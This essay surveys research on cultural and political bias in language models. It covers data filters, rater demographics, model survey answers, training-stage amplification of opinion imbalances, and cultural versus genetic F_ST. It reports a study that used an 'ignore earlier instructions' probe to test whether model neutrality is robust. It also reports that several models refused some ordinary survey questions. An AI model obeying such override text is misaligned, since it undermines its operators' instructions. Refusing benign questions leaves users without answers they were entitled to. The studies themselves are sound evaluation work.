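Suppose the average probability is 1/30 for an encyclopedia article and 1/80 for a forum post in a regional dialect. Their perplexities are 30 and 80, so a cut-off of 50 would keep the article and remove the post, even if the post gives sensible advice. Other developers use lists of banned words, train a classifier to separate good pages from bad, or use a large language model to score each page.

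Several studies have found that the filters used to select training text exclude some groups' writing more than others'. In 2021 Dodge and colleagues found that the word list used to filter C4, an influential corpus from Google, removed a disproportionate amount of African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* describes two later findings. Gururangan and colleagues reported in 2022 that filters trained on Wikipedia and similar text favoured writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas, and Lucy and colleagues reported in 2024 that quality filters often excluded whole communities and topics.

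In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) extended this work to 12 open English corpora and 16 automated filters. They found that 13 of the filters were more likely to remove AAL than the English associated with white Americans. Without the word list, C4 has 395 million documents, and a classifier labelled 447,032 of them as AAL. The list removes about 8% of all documents but 37% of those labelled AAL. Selecting for educational writing has a stronger effect. AAL makes up about 0.03% of FineWeb, a large English corpus, but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, its educational subset.

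Even these small shares are probably too high. Three native speakers checked a sample of the C4 texts that the classifier had labelled as AAL, and found that more than half had no features of AAL. Many of these were lists of search terms and rappers' names. They judged 51% of the texts in the filtered corpus that did have such features unlikely to be by a native speaker, and some came from companies imitating AAL in their marketing. Geneticists don't have this problem, because people who contribute DNA to a study can't imitate the DNA of another group.

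Two of the three filters that did not disfavour AAL had used Wikipedia as an example of good text, and most filters favoured transcripts of spoken AAL over tweets and song lyrics. A preference for text that resembles Wikipedia therefore doesn't fully explain the results. Few transcripts of spoken AAL are online, however, and Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filtering.

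Filters can also remove text about particular groups, whoever wrote it. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four filters on English sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences flagged by at least one filter, a list of sexual terms also used in building C4 flagged 61.4% of those that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men. It flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Because these rates exclude sentences that no filter flagged, they don't show how much of all writing about women a developer would lose. Two linguistics students would have kept 88.5% of the flagged text they reviewed, but they saw only 500 sentences, and the team had chosen the sample to include many on which the automated systems disagreed.

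Filters may also be stricter in some languages than in others. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) found that the Lithuanian documents in FineWeb2 had much higher educational value on average than those in other languages. A language's share of a filtered corpus therefore depends on both how much its speakers have written and how well the filter suits the language.

### Who compares the answers

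Far fewer people take part in post-training. For Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference, a public collection of about 40,000 comparisons between answers, two contractors hired more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and territories. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports where these raters were in more detail than most such projects do.

The raters worked in separate groups, so the list of countries makes the project look more varied than it was. Among those who judged general requests in English, 57.3% were in the United States, 16.9% in the United Kingdom and 10.8% in Canada. With Australia and New Zealand, the total was 89%. South Africa, at 0.1%, was the only African country with a share above 0.05%. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so its representation ratio in this group is about 14. India has nearly 18% of the world's people but had 2.8% of the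 raters, so its ratio is about 0.16.

The programming group was more varied, with 19.9% in India and 15.4% in Egypt, but a choice between two pieces of code reveals little about anyone's values. The multilingual group had its largest share (12.9%) in China and covered 13 languages, including Dutch and Polish but not Arabic, Hindi or Swahili. Wang and colleagues chose this group's requests roughly in proportion to how often each language appeared in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had volunteered by April 2023. The languages therefore reflect who used ChatGPT early and was willing to share their conversations.

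The contractors also required a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for programming. That makes sense for judging technical answers, but it favours educated people, whose values tend to be more Western.

How Wang and colleagues handled disagreement probably matters as much as where the raters lived. Three to five people rated each pair of answers on a scale from −3 to 3, where the sign shows which answer they preferred and the size shows how strongly. The team kept the three closest ratings, and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than 2 points. Suppose a widow asks whether to move in with her son, and one answer advises her to keep her own home while the other advises her to move. Five raters give −2, −2, 1, 2 and 2, with positive numbers favouring the move. The average is 0.2, almost a tie. But the three closest ratings are 1, 2 and 2, so the two negative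 ratings are dropped and the dataset records a clear preference for moving.

This filtering is a reasonable way to remove a careless rater who has missed an error. On questions about values, though, it can remove a minority view, much as geneticists discarded data they already had from UK Biobank's non-European participants. It also inflates agreement among raters, and Wang and colleagues attribute the high agreement they report partly to the filtering.

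Other projects have had trouble finding a broad range of raters. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) note in *PLURAL* that PRISM, a preference dataset, had participants from 75 countries, but over 40% of them were from the United States and the United Kingdom. For their own study, they needed people in five countries to evaluate answers, but Prolific, a website for recruiting paid participants, didn't have enough people in Malaysia or Zimbabwe.

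A rater's country may also have little influence on the result if the rater has to follow someone else's rules. A worker in Nairobi who applies an American company's guidelines may contribute very little of her own judgement, even if she does a lot of the work. Kenya is a major centre of data work for AI, and Wilson and colleagues surveyed 134 workers there, who described low pay and no compensation for exposure to graphic content.

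### What other models contribute

Raters can choose only between the answers they see, and other models usually write those answers. Seventeen models wrote the answers in HelpSteer3. If both answers tell a widow to keep her own home, a rater who thinks she should live with her son can mark one as better written or reject both, but cannot record that view as a preference.

Some developers have also replaced the raters with models. In UltraFeedback and Nectar, two preference datasets from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 judged the answers. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 gives higher ratings to its own answers and to those of models trained to respond similarly. Developers can train such a model by distillation, which uses another model's outputs as training data. A model can therefore acquire another company's choices about values even if its own developer never hired a rater.

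Models also write pretraining text. Wilson and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Phi-4, for which about 40% of some 10 trillion training tokens were synthetic, or generated by other models. This could increase a skew. Suppose that 30% of the relevant human text favours the widow moving in with her son, but the model generating synthetic text recommends it 10% of the time. In a corpus that is 40% synthetic, the share falls to 22% (0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10%). Repeating the process with a model trained on that corpus could reduce it further. But developers can also use synthetic text to reduce a skew, if they instruct the generating model to write from less common points of view.

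Agarwal and colleagues attempted something like this by having models turn the survey answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 preference comparisons. To limit the influence of any one model, they chose at random among models from OpenAI (American), Mistral (French) and DeepSeek (Chinese). That only works if the models' biases differ, and they may not differ much. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that ten Chinese and ten American models all answered questions about values more like Americans than like Chinese people.

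### Why text is harder to count than people

Counts of genetic ancestry have problems, such as the repeated counting of participants in GWAS totals, but researchers can infer each participant's ancestry from their genome. The language of a web page is much weaker evidence of its author's culture. English pages include sermons from Lagos and divorce advice from Leeds. A model's fluency in a language also doesn't guarantee that it reflects the values of that language's speakers. Agarwal and colleagues describe models built for Hindi and Arabic speakers as "fluent but foreign" because they still reflect American values.

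Volume is also a poor guide to how many people wrote a corpus. Suppose one blogger has written a million words and 1,000 other people have written 1,000 words each. Survey statisticians use a formula for the effective size of a sample with unequal weights:

effective number of authors = (total words)² / (sum of the squares of each author's words)

Here the formula gives 2,000,000² / (1,000,000² + 1,000 × 1,000²), or about 4. If every word counts equally, an average calculated from this corpus is about as reliable as one from four people who wrote equal amounts, even though 1,001 people contributed. Nobody can do this calculation for the whole web, because many pages don't name an author and some people write under several names.

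People also write selectively about their values. In a village where everyone looks after elderly parents at home, nobody has much reason to publish an argument for doing so. Where people dispute the custom, there may be thousands of articles about it, many by people who want it to end. A corpus can therefore contain more criticism of a norm than support for it, even if most people follow the norm contentedly. A survey avoids this problem by asking everyone the same question.

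Outsiders don't know which text the leading models learned from. Deas and colleagues could not examine the corpora behind OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's Llama 3, because neither company had released them. Developers also choose how heavily to use each source, so a language that accounts for 1% of crawled pages may make up more or less than 1% of the training text.

Common Crawl's language shares seem to be a useful stand-in for some purposes. Burkert and colleagues tested more than 50 models and found that translation quality correlated strongly (0.86) with the logarithm of a language's share of the crawl. This is good evidence that the amount of text affects how well models handle a language, but weak evidence about values. A Tamil recipe can help a model learn Tamil grammar without teaching it what Tamil speakers think children owe their parents.

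## Do a model's expressed values follow the make-up of its data?

The corpora and raters behind language models lean towards English speakers and Americans, and so do the models' answers to questions about values. This doesn't prove that the data caused the lean, because developers make many other choices that could have the same effect. To find out, researchers have to vary the data and keep everything else the same. They have done this several times for post-training but hardly ever for pretraining.

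### How models answer surveys

The first studies tested OpenAI's GPT models. In 2023 Atari and colleagues found that GPT answered the World Values Survey most like people in countries culturally close to the United States. Tao and colleagues later compared five GPT models with the Integrated Values Survey. According to the summary in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026), all five resembled people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When told which country to answer for, the later models matched 71% to 81% of countries more closely, but some of the Western lean remained.

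One American company made all of these models, so its own choices might explain the results. Models from China are a good test of this, since the Chinese government requires them to embody socialist values. Haslett and colleagues gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models, all from 2025 or earlier. In the first, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, respondents rate how well each of 36 statements about matters such as loyalty and fairness describes them. The second consisted of 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether actions such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The team asked each model each question 20 times. They compared the models' answers with those of about 500 people in each country on the first questionnaire and over 2,300 in each on the second.

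The team rescaled each person's and each model's answers to average zero, which removes any general tendency to give high or low ratings, and then calculated the cosine similarity between each person and each model. The similarity is 1 if the two have the same pattern of high and low ratings, 0 if their patterns are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

On the World Values Survey questions, the models' similarity to Chinese respondents was 0.30 lower on average than their similarity to Americans. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models (roughly 0.285) than for American ones (roughly 0.315). On the moral questionnaire the gap was about 0.18, and the developer's country made no detectable difference. Prompting had small effects. On the World Values Survey questions, asking in the respondents' own language raised the similarity by 0.042, and telling the model that it shared their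 nationality raised it by 0.038.

A few topics account for much of the gap. The models and the American respondents rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable. On the moral questionnaire, the models and the Americans gave their highest ratings to statements about protecting others from harm, while Chinese participants gave these statements average ratings.

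Five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2, refused at least one World Values Survey question all 20 times, so the main comparison on that survey covers only 15 models. On the moral questionnaire, even the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese participants' answers, which suggests that the Chinese participants were harder to resemble in general. All 20 models still leaned towards Americans by substantially more than the Chinese average did.

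Czolgowski and Iyasele tested three open models, from the United States, Poland and China, and also found that the models had no advantage in matching respondents from their own countries. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, matched Chinese respondents less closely than any of the three models matched respondents from any other country. It is much smaller than the other two, which may explain some of its poor performance.

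### How models give advice

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested the advice chatbots give, because people rarely ask them to rate things like divorce from 1 to 10, as surveys do. The study gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten dilemmas from users in ten countries, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. Two other language models scored the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family and community first) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted an anchor from each score. The anchor was a score for the user's country based on a related question in the World Values Survey.

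On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the anchors. The gap was +1.85 for Nigeria and +0.82 for India, but −0.43 for Japan, where the advice was more collectivist than the anchors. Jeripity Venkata attributes this reversal to an outdated stereotype of Japan in the training text.

But the anchors are doubtful. Four of Japan's ten are at the maximum of 5.00. Jeripity Venkata explains this as the national average reaching the end of the scale, but that can happen only if every respondent gives the most extreme answer. Two of the four come from question 45 of the survey, which Jeripity Venkata treats as a question about divorce, whereas Haslett and colleagues give divorce as question 185 of the same wave. If the four maximum anchors were 4 instead of 5, the average of Japan's anchors would fall from 4.11 to 3.71. The advice to Japanese users averaged 3.68, so the reversal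 would almost disappear.

The advice scores are more informative because they don't depend on the anchors. When the prompt was in English and stated the user's country, the average score was 3.05 for India, 3.50 for Japan, 3.78 for Nigeria and 4.40 for Germany, so the models adjust their advice to the user's country. But they gave Nigerian users more individualist advice than they gave Japanese users, even though religion is far more important to Nigerians than to Japanese people in the survey. The models may therefore be relying on a stereotype of Japan.

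Switching to the user's language while still stating the country made Claude's advice slightly more collectivist and Gemini's slightly more individualist, and had no clear effect on GPT-5.4's. The two judges that gave all these scores were themselves language models, which may share the lean they were meant to measure. Their scores also agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.575.

### Whether a model's survey answers are reliable

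A model's answer can depend on the layout of the question. In an extreme case from *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), three pretrained models that had not yet gone through post-training picked the first option on multiple-choice opinion questions at least 94.9% of the time. The team concluded that these answers revealed nothing about values.

A model that nearly always picks the first option will look politically neutral on any test where that option is sometimes left-wing and sometimes right-wing, whatever its corpus contained. According to Czolgowski and Iyasele, David Rozado found that most chat models lean left while their pretrained versions are fairly neutral. The pretrained models may look neutral only because they favor the first option, so this finding doesn't settle whether models' political leanings come from pretraining or post-training.

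Post-trained models follow instructions better, but rewording a question or reordering its options can still change their answers. Language ability is another complication. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open models on moral dilemmas that speakers of six languages had judged in their own language. On a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.75 in English against English speakers' judgements, but only 0.32 in Hindi against Hindi speakers'. The models may have learned values that differ from Hindi speakers' values, or they may simply be worse at Hindi.

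Haslett and colleagues repeated each question 20 times in the same wording, which averages out randomness in a model's answers but not the effect of the wording. However, all the models leaned towards American rather than Chinese respondents on two questionnaires with different questions and scales. If the answers were merely unstable, we would expect the models to lean in different directions, so the direction of the lean is better established than its size.

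### Comparing models with their own corpora

Because the leading models' training data are secret, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied three models with public corpora: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They used other language models to find documents that supported or opposed eight kinds of policy, such as restricting migration or expanding welfare. They then calculated each corpus's stance on each policy, which runs from −1 to 1:

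stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

To measure the models' own stances, the team used 239 statements from European voting-advice tools. They presented each statement in 72 versions and collected 30 answers to each version, so that the result would not depend on any single wording.

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6 in the pretraining corpora and 4.5 to 6.3 in OLMo's post-training data. The models' stances correlated with those of the data at 0.88 on average. OLMo's pretrained version already leaned the same way as the finished model.

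This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. It rests on only eight policies, and the stances in the four pretraining corpora were almost the same, with an average correlation of 0.96 between corpora. A model's stances would therefore match those in a corpus it wasn't trained on about as well as those in its own. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show that changing the data would change the model.

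Models also seem to learn values without copying the text that expresses them. Farid and colleagues searched training data for the wording of more than 26,000 answers to moral questions and found only about 3% verbatim overlap. Counting documents that openly take a position may therefore miss much of the text that shaped a model's values.

A better test would be to change the pretraining data and see whether the model's values change. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, seem to have come closest to doing this. They further pretrained an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and train) on media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. From this and five other studies, they conclude that state control of the media influences models through their training data. One of the other studies found that models answer questions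 about governments more favourably when responding in the languages of countries with less media freedom.

Additional pretraining isn't the same as pretraining on a different mixture from the start, because a model may be influenced more by the text it sees last. No one appears to have pretrained several copies of a large model from scratch on corpora that differ only in whose values they contain, which would be very expensive.

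### What a model keeps from pretraining

Another approach is to keep the preference data the same and change the pretrained model. This is possible with reward models because developers usually adapt them from existing language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every word or word piece in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. In earlier work, some of the same researchers compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama favored versions of "Freedom".

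The new study found a similar pattern across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. Reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than those built on Gemma did, and words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma already differed in the same way.

The team also trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same data and settings for both. The gap between the two was widest at the beginning, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stayed about the same. Removing most of the gap took about 100,000 comparisons, more than twice as many as HelpSteer3-Preference contains. After that many comparisons, reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma models.

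Polygenic scores don't have this problem. Two teams that fit a score to the same data by the same method will get the same weights, because the method doesn't start from an earlier model with existing biases.

The experiment shows that a reward model inherits values from the pretrained model it is built on, though one-word answers are a limited test. It does not show whether the make-up of the training corpus explains those values, since neither Google nor Meta has published its corpus.

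The mathematics of preference optimisation helps explain why an initial lean can survive. Christian and colleagues give the theoretical result of training a model against a reward model as:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and a larger β lets training move the model further from its starting point. Suppose a pretrained model advises a young woman to put her own plans first 80% of the time and her family first 20%, odds of 4 to 1. Raters prefer the family-first answer 73% of the time, so the reward model scores it one point higher. If β is 1, training divides the odds by e, or about 2.7, leaving about 1.5 to 1. The model still advises her to put her own plans first about 60% of the time, even though raters usually prefer the family-first answer.

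A larger β would overcome the model's lean but could then overshoot the raters' preference. If β is 3, the model gives the family-first answer about 83% of the time, more often than the raters preferred it. The model can also overshoot when the raters share its lean. If 73% of them had preferred the own-plans answer, a β of 1 would have raised that answer's share from 80% to about 92%, higher than either starting figure. Actual training only approximates this formula, but the same two effects appear in experiments.

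*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined the internals of 14 models, seven pretrained and seven post-trained. It found that internal patterns distinguishing moral concepts such as care and loyalty form during pretraining, and that post-training changes only some of them. Artificially strengthening one of these patterns shifted the model's moral judgements as expected, so the models use the patterns in making those judgements. However, a model can distinguish loyalty from fairness without preferring either.

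### How quickly post-training changes a model's positions

Even if pretraining leaves a lasting lean, post-training can change a model's positions quickly. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four pretrained models on two public collections of sample answers. During training, they repeatedly tested the models with 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, opposed or neutral.

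Training the same small Llama model on the two collections changed its answers about immigration in different ways. WildChat contains real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. Training on it raised the probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first 9% of training. Alpaca is a synthetic collection of everyday tasks. Training on it left the model about as neutral as before but raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 15 percentage points.

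Preference optimisation usually had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets often take nearly the same position, which gives the training little to reinforce. But one method made supportive answers on climate change 27 points more likely. When the team built a dataset in which the paired answers clearly disagreed, preference optimisation did change the models' positions, and the results depended on the algorithm.

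These findings don't contradict the evidence about pretraining, because Bhatia and colleagues measured only what changed after it. Sample answers seem to strongly influence whether a chatbot takes sides in a familiar debate. The pretrained model's leanings probably matter more on questions that the post-training data don't cover, or on which the raters' choices reveal little about their values.

### What happens when the mixture changes

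Liu and colleagues controlled the mixture of opinions in the training data. They used Pew Research Center survey questions that the majorities of two groups of Americans answered differently. One pair was Democrats and Republicans, and the other pairs differed in education or religion. For each pair, the team built 11 training sets, raising the first group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

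They trained three pretrained models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on these sets. Every model began with supervised fine-tuning on the survey answers. Some had no further training, while others went on to direct preference optimisation, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or both in either order, for a total of five training paths. GRPO is a type of reinforcement learning in which the model produces several answers to the same question and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

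The first measure is the agreement score:

agreement = (answers matching group 1's majority) / (answers matching group 1's majority + answers matching group 2's majority)

The second compares agreement with p, the share of the training answers that came from group 1:

amplification = agreement − p, if p is above 0.5

amplification = p − agreement, if p is below 0.5

In an invented example, 70% of the training answers are Democratic, so p is 0.7. On a test of 100 questions, the model matches the Democratic majority 81 times, the Republican majority 9 times and neither 10 times. Its agreement is 81/(81 + 9) = 0.90, and its amplification is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. A model that reflected its training data proportionally would have an amplification of zero.

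Liu and colleagues tested the models on questions that the training data had covered in different words. All five training paths amplified the imbalance for every model and every pair of groups. The team counted only each model's most probable answer, which can exaggerate an imbalance. A model that gave the Democratic answer a probability of 70% on every question would always pick it and score 1. But the amplification remained in each check the team ran, which were using the full probabilities, changing the prompts and mixing in general training data.

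The training algorithm affected amplification more than the model did. Amplification was weakest when training ended with GRPO and stronger with supervised fine-tuning or direct preference optimisation. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO has less effect once most of the model's answers are the same, because it depends on differences between them.

When the models reasoned in writing before answering, their agreement followed the training mixture almost exactly. This is encouraging because many current models reason before they answer. However, GPT-5.4 wrote the reasoning chains for this part of the experiment and may have influenced the results.

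On questions that the training data hadn't covered, the models still shifted towards the group with more training answers, but less than proportionally, and making the mixture more unequal than 70 to 30 had little further effect. Amplification therefore seems most likely on controversies that developers deliberately include in their training data. The experiment used only American opinions and fairly small models, and it treated each group's majority answer as the view of the whole group.

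### Amplification and sampling error

Amplification differs from ordinary sampling error, which is random and shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose half of a country favours a policy. A random survey of 1,000 people will usually put support between 47% and 53%, and a survey of 10,000 between 49% and 51%. If the interviewers visit only one region, they may find 70% support, and interviewing more people there won't correct the estimate. Geneticists have the same problem with mostly European samples.

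A model trained on those answers might then favour the policy 90% of the time. The extra 20 points always favour the larger group and come from the training method, so there is no reason to expect more data of the same kind to remove them.

A GWAS that pools populations doesn't exaggerate its sample in this way. Suppose an allele is equally common in two populations but raises a trait by 0.20 in the first and 0.10 in the second. If 70% of the participants come from the first population, the pooled estimate will be about 0.17, which is closer to the true effect in the larger group but still between the two.

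A language model trained on proportional data may therefore still underrepresent minority views. If 70% of people hold one view and 30% hold another, a model trained on data with those shares could give the minority's answer only 10% of the time.

### Removing a lean, or passing it on

Liu and colleagues next tried to undo the imbalances they had created. They made 11 versions of Llama with Democratic agreement scores between 0.00 and 0.99, and trained each one further on new mixtures. Supervised fine-tuning removed the lean most predictably, though it is also one of the methods that amplify imbalances most. A second round of it on a roughly balanced mixture brought every version back to about 0.5. Direct preference optimisation on balanced data left the models close to where they had started, and to reach balance, the most partisan versions needed data in which the other party had a clear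 majority. For some versions, no mixture worked if the training path included GRPO.

A model with an agreement score of 0.5 may not be neutral in every situation. The team instructed models to ignore earlier instructions and choose the answer of the party they agreed with less. Among models trained in two stages, this reversed 58% of the relevant answers from those that had been neutral throughout, but only 5% to 7% from those that had started partisan and become neutral later. Agreement scores alone would not have distinguished these models.

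Reducing a mismatch for some groups can increase it for others. Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned the Polish model Bielik on fewer than 1,200 examples representing the five groups it matched worst, which reduced its measured bias by 16.8%. Afterwards, the groups it matched worst were elderly Chinese people instead of Americans.

Leanings can also spread through distillation. Liu and colleagues used versions of Llama with leanings on party politics, education or religion as teachers for three smaller models. The teachers answered 5,000 questions from each of three standard tests, covering common-sense language puzzles, general knowledge and school mathematics. None of the questions asked for the opinions under study. Yet in every combination of teacher, student and test, the student shifted towards its teacher's opinions, even when it came from a different model family and was trained only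 on mathematics.

This may be part of the reason Chinese models answer like Americans. Haslett and colleagues note that OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of GPT models, and suggest that distillation could have passed on their values. But the experiment used teacher models that had been deliberately trained to have strong leanings, so a model trained on an ordinary chatbot's mathematics solutions would probably pick up less.

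## Do values vary between populations in the way genes do?

A model's lean towards American views matters only as far as other people's views differ from Americans'. Populations differ more in their values than in their genes, as measured by F_ST, which social scientists borrowed from genetics. But most disagreement about values is between people in the same country.

### How F_ST works

F_ST is the share of all variation that lies between populations:

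F_ST = (H_T − H_S) / H_T

H is the diversity, the chance that two randomly chosen copies of the same place in the genome carry different alleles. For H_T, the two copies can come from anywhere in the pooled population. For H_S, both come from the same population, and geneticists average this chance over all the populations. Researchers compare people's answers to questions about values in the same way.

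Suppose that 80% of people in one country, and 40% in another of the same size, believe that adults should live near their parents. If a share p of a group holds a belief, two random members differ with a probability of 2 × p × (1 − p):

pooled population (60%): H_T = 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48

first country (80%): 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

second country (40%): 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48

average of the two countries: H_S = 0.40

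F_ST = (0.48 − 0.40) / 0.48 = 0.17

Only about a sixth of the variation in this belief lies between the two countries, even though most people in one hold it and most people in the other don't.

F_ST is 0 if the two populations have the same mix of answers, and 1 if everyone in one says yes and everyone in the other says no. In between, it rises with the square of the gap between the shares who say yes. If one country's share is as far above 50% as the other's is below, a gap of 10 percentage points gives an F_ST of 0.01 and a gap of 30 points gives 0.09. A tenfold difference in F_ST therefore corresponds to a gap only about three times as wide.

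### Values and genes side by side

Muthukrishna and colleagues applied the formula to the World Values Survey answers of 170,247 people in 80 countries, collected between 2005 and 2014. They averaged F_ST over the questions whose answers they thought people could learn from each other. People in some countries choose extreme answers more readily than people in others, so the researchers merged answers such as "very important" and "rather important" into one allele. This makes the distances between countries conservative, since two countries that lean the same way count as alike even if one leans much further.

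Canada is the closest country to the United States, at 0.026. Britain is at 0.046, India at 0.093, Japan at 0.115, China at 0.150 and Egypt at 0.234. On a question that divides people evenly overall, China's 0.150 corresponds to a gap of about 39 percentage points. That may be an overestimate, because the paper's formula for questions with fixed answers divides by the number of populations minus one, which for two equal populations gives twice the F_ST of the method above. If the published distances use that formula, the gap is about 27 points.

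Genetic F_ST values are usually much smaller than cultural ones. For *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (2020), Handley and Mathew asked 759 people from four herding peoples in northern Kenya about 49 norms on subjects such as cattle raiding, punishment and family life. They found cultural F_ST values between 0.087 and 0.215, which they describe as about ten times the relevant genetic estimates.

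| Populations compared | F_ST for values | F_ST for genes | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Canada | 0.026 | – | Muthukrishna and colleagues |
| United States and China | 0.150 | – | Muthukrishna and colleagues |
| Hong Kong and mainland China | 0.085 | 0.001 | Muthukrishna and colleagues |
| Hong Kong and Britain | – | 0.040 | Muthukrishna and colleagues |
| Ethnic groups in northern Kenya | 0.087 to 0.215 | – | Handley and Mathew |
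| 27 neighbouring ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo | – | at most 0.002 | Handley and Mathew |

The ratio of ten is only a rough guide. It is nearly 90 between Hong Kong and mainland China, and probably well below ten between populations on different continents, whose genes differ more. Hong Kong is about 40 times further from Britain genetically than from China, yet Muthukrishna and colleagues describe it as culturally similar to both, after more than a century of British influence. Genetic distance helps geneticists predict where a polygenic score will lose accuracy, but it is a poor guide to values. Its correlation with countries' cultural distance from the United States is only about 0.2.

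### Most disagreement is between compatriots

Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2015), in *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity*, calculated F_ST across 76 countries and found that 7.4% of the variation in survey answers lay between countries and 92.6% within them. In the average country, differences between ethnic groups accounted for only 1.2% of the variation.

They also worked out how often two random people from the same country give different answers to a random question. The average was 53%, ranging from 43% in Jordan to 60% in Zambia. Together with the 7.4%, this implies that two random people from anywhere in the 76 countries would differ about 57% of the time (0.53/0.926). A chatbot therefore can't reliably predict a user's opinion on most questions from her country alone.

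National averages obscure more variation in some countries than in others. Muthukrishna and colleagues found an average F_ST of 0.11 between regions of India, slightly more than the distance between India as a whole and the United States. The figure was 0.09 for the European Union, 0.05 for China and 0.01 for the United States. Because regions of the United States are so alike, American developers may underestimate how much people disagree within other countries.

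Small shares of variation can still matter. Desmet and colleagues found that, in the average country, a person's ethnic group helped predict their answers to 43% of questions, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Civil conflict was also more likely in countries where ethnic and cultural differences overlapped more.

### Why a person's answers reveal their country

Even if nearly all the variation in values lies within countries, it is fairly easy to tell where someone comes from by their values, given enough answers. Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025), in *Machine Learning Culture*, trained a program for each pair of countries to predict which of the two a respondent came from, using up to 189 answers from the World Values Survey. They tested each program on people who were not in its training data, half from each country, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The programs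 were right 95.5% of the time on average when one of the countries was the United States, and 97.8% when one was China.

Many answers together can identify a person's country even if each one is a weak clue. Suppose that 60% of people in one country and 40% in another say yes to a question. The question's F_ST is 0.04, and guessing someone's country from their answer alone is right 60% of the time. Now suppose there are 100 such questions, with unrelated answers. People in the first country say yes about 60 times and people in the second about 40 times, so guessing the first country for anyone with more than 50 yeses is right about 98% of the time. Answers to real questions are correlated, so each one adds less information, but some questions separate countries much better than the ones in this example. Geneticists infer ancestry in the same way, from small differences in frequency at many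 places in the genome.

Guessing a person's answers from her country doesn't work nearly as well. Someone who knows that a person comes from the first country can predict her answer to any one question only 60% of the time. A chatbot might work out a user's country from her messages and still be wrong about her views on divorce.

The programs' accuracy also measures cultural distance, and it correlates with F_ST at 0.76 for distances from the United States and 0.63 for distances from China. But the two measures sometimes differ sharply. India is among the countries furthest from the United States in Liew and colleagues' results, while by F_ST it is closer to the United States than Japan is. Sweden is among the closest to China in their results but one of the more distant by F_ST. This may be because a program can identify a country from a few distinctive answers, whereas F_ST averages over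 every question. The programs may also pick up national habits of answering surveys, so high accuracy isn't purely evidence of different values.

### Which groups, and which questions?

The largest differences in values aren't always between countries, the units that surveys sample. In northern Kenya, Handley and Mathew found an F_ST of at most 0.058 between clans or territorial sections of the same ethnic group, and at least 0.087 between ethnic groups. An average for Kenya would combine peoples who may differ as much as Americans and Chinese people do, although the comparison is loose because the Kenyan study asked about norms that matter to herders. In that study, the predicted chance that a person would endorse helping a stranger from another group fell by nearly half as F_ST between the two groups rose from 0.05 to 0.15.

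Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues (2022), in *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, note that culture can also cluster by class, occupation, religion or political alignment. These groupings cut across countries, so a surgeon in Mumbai may share more views with a surgeon in Boston than with a farm labourer in her own state.

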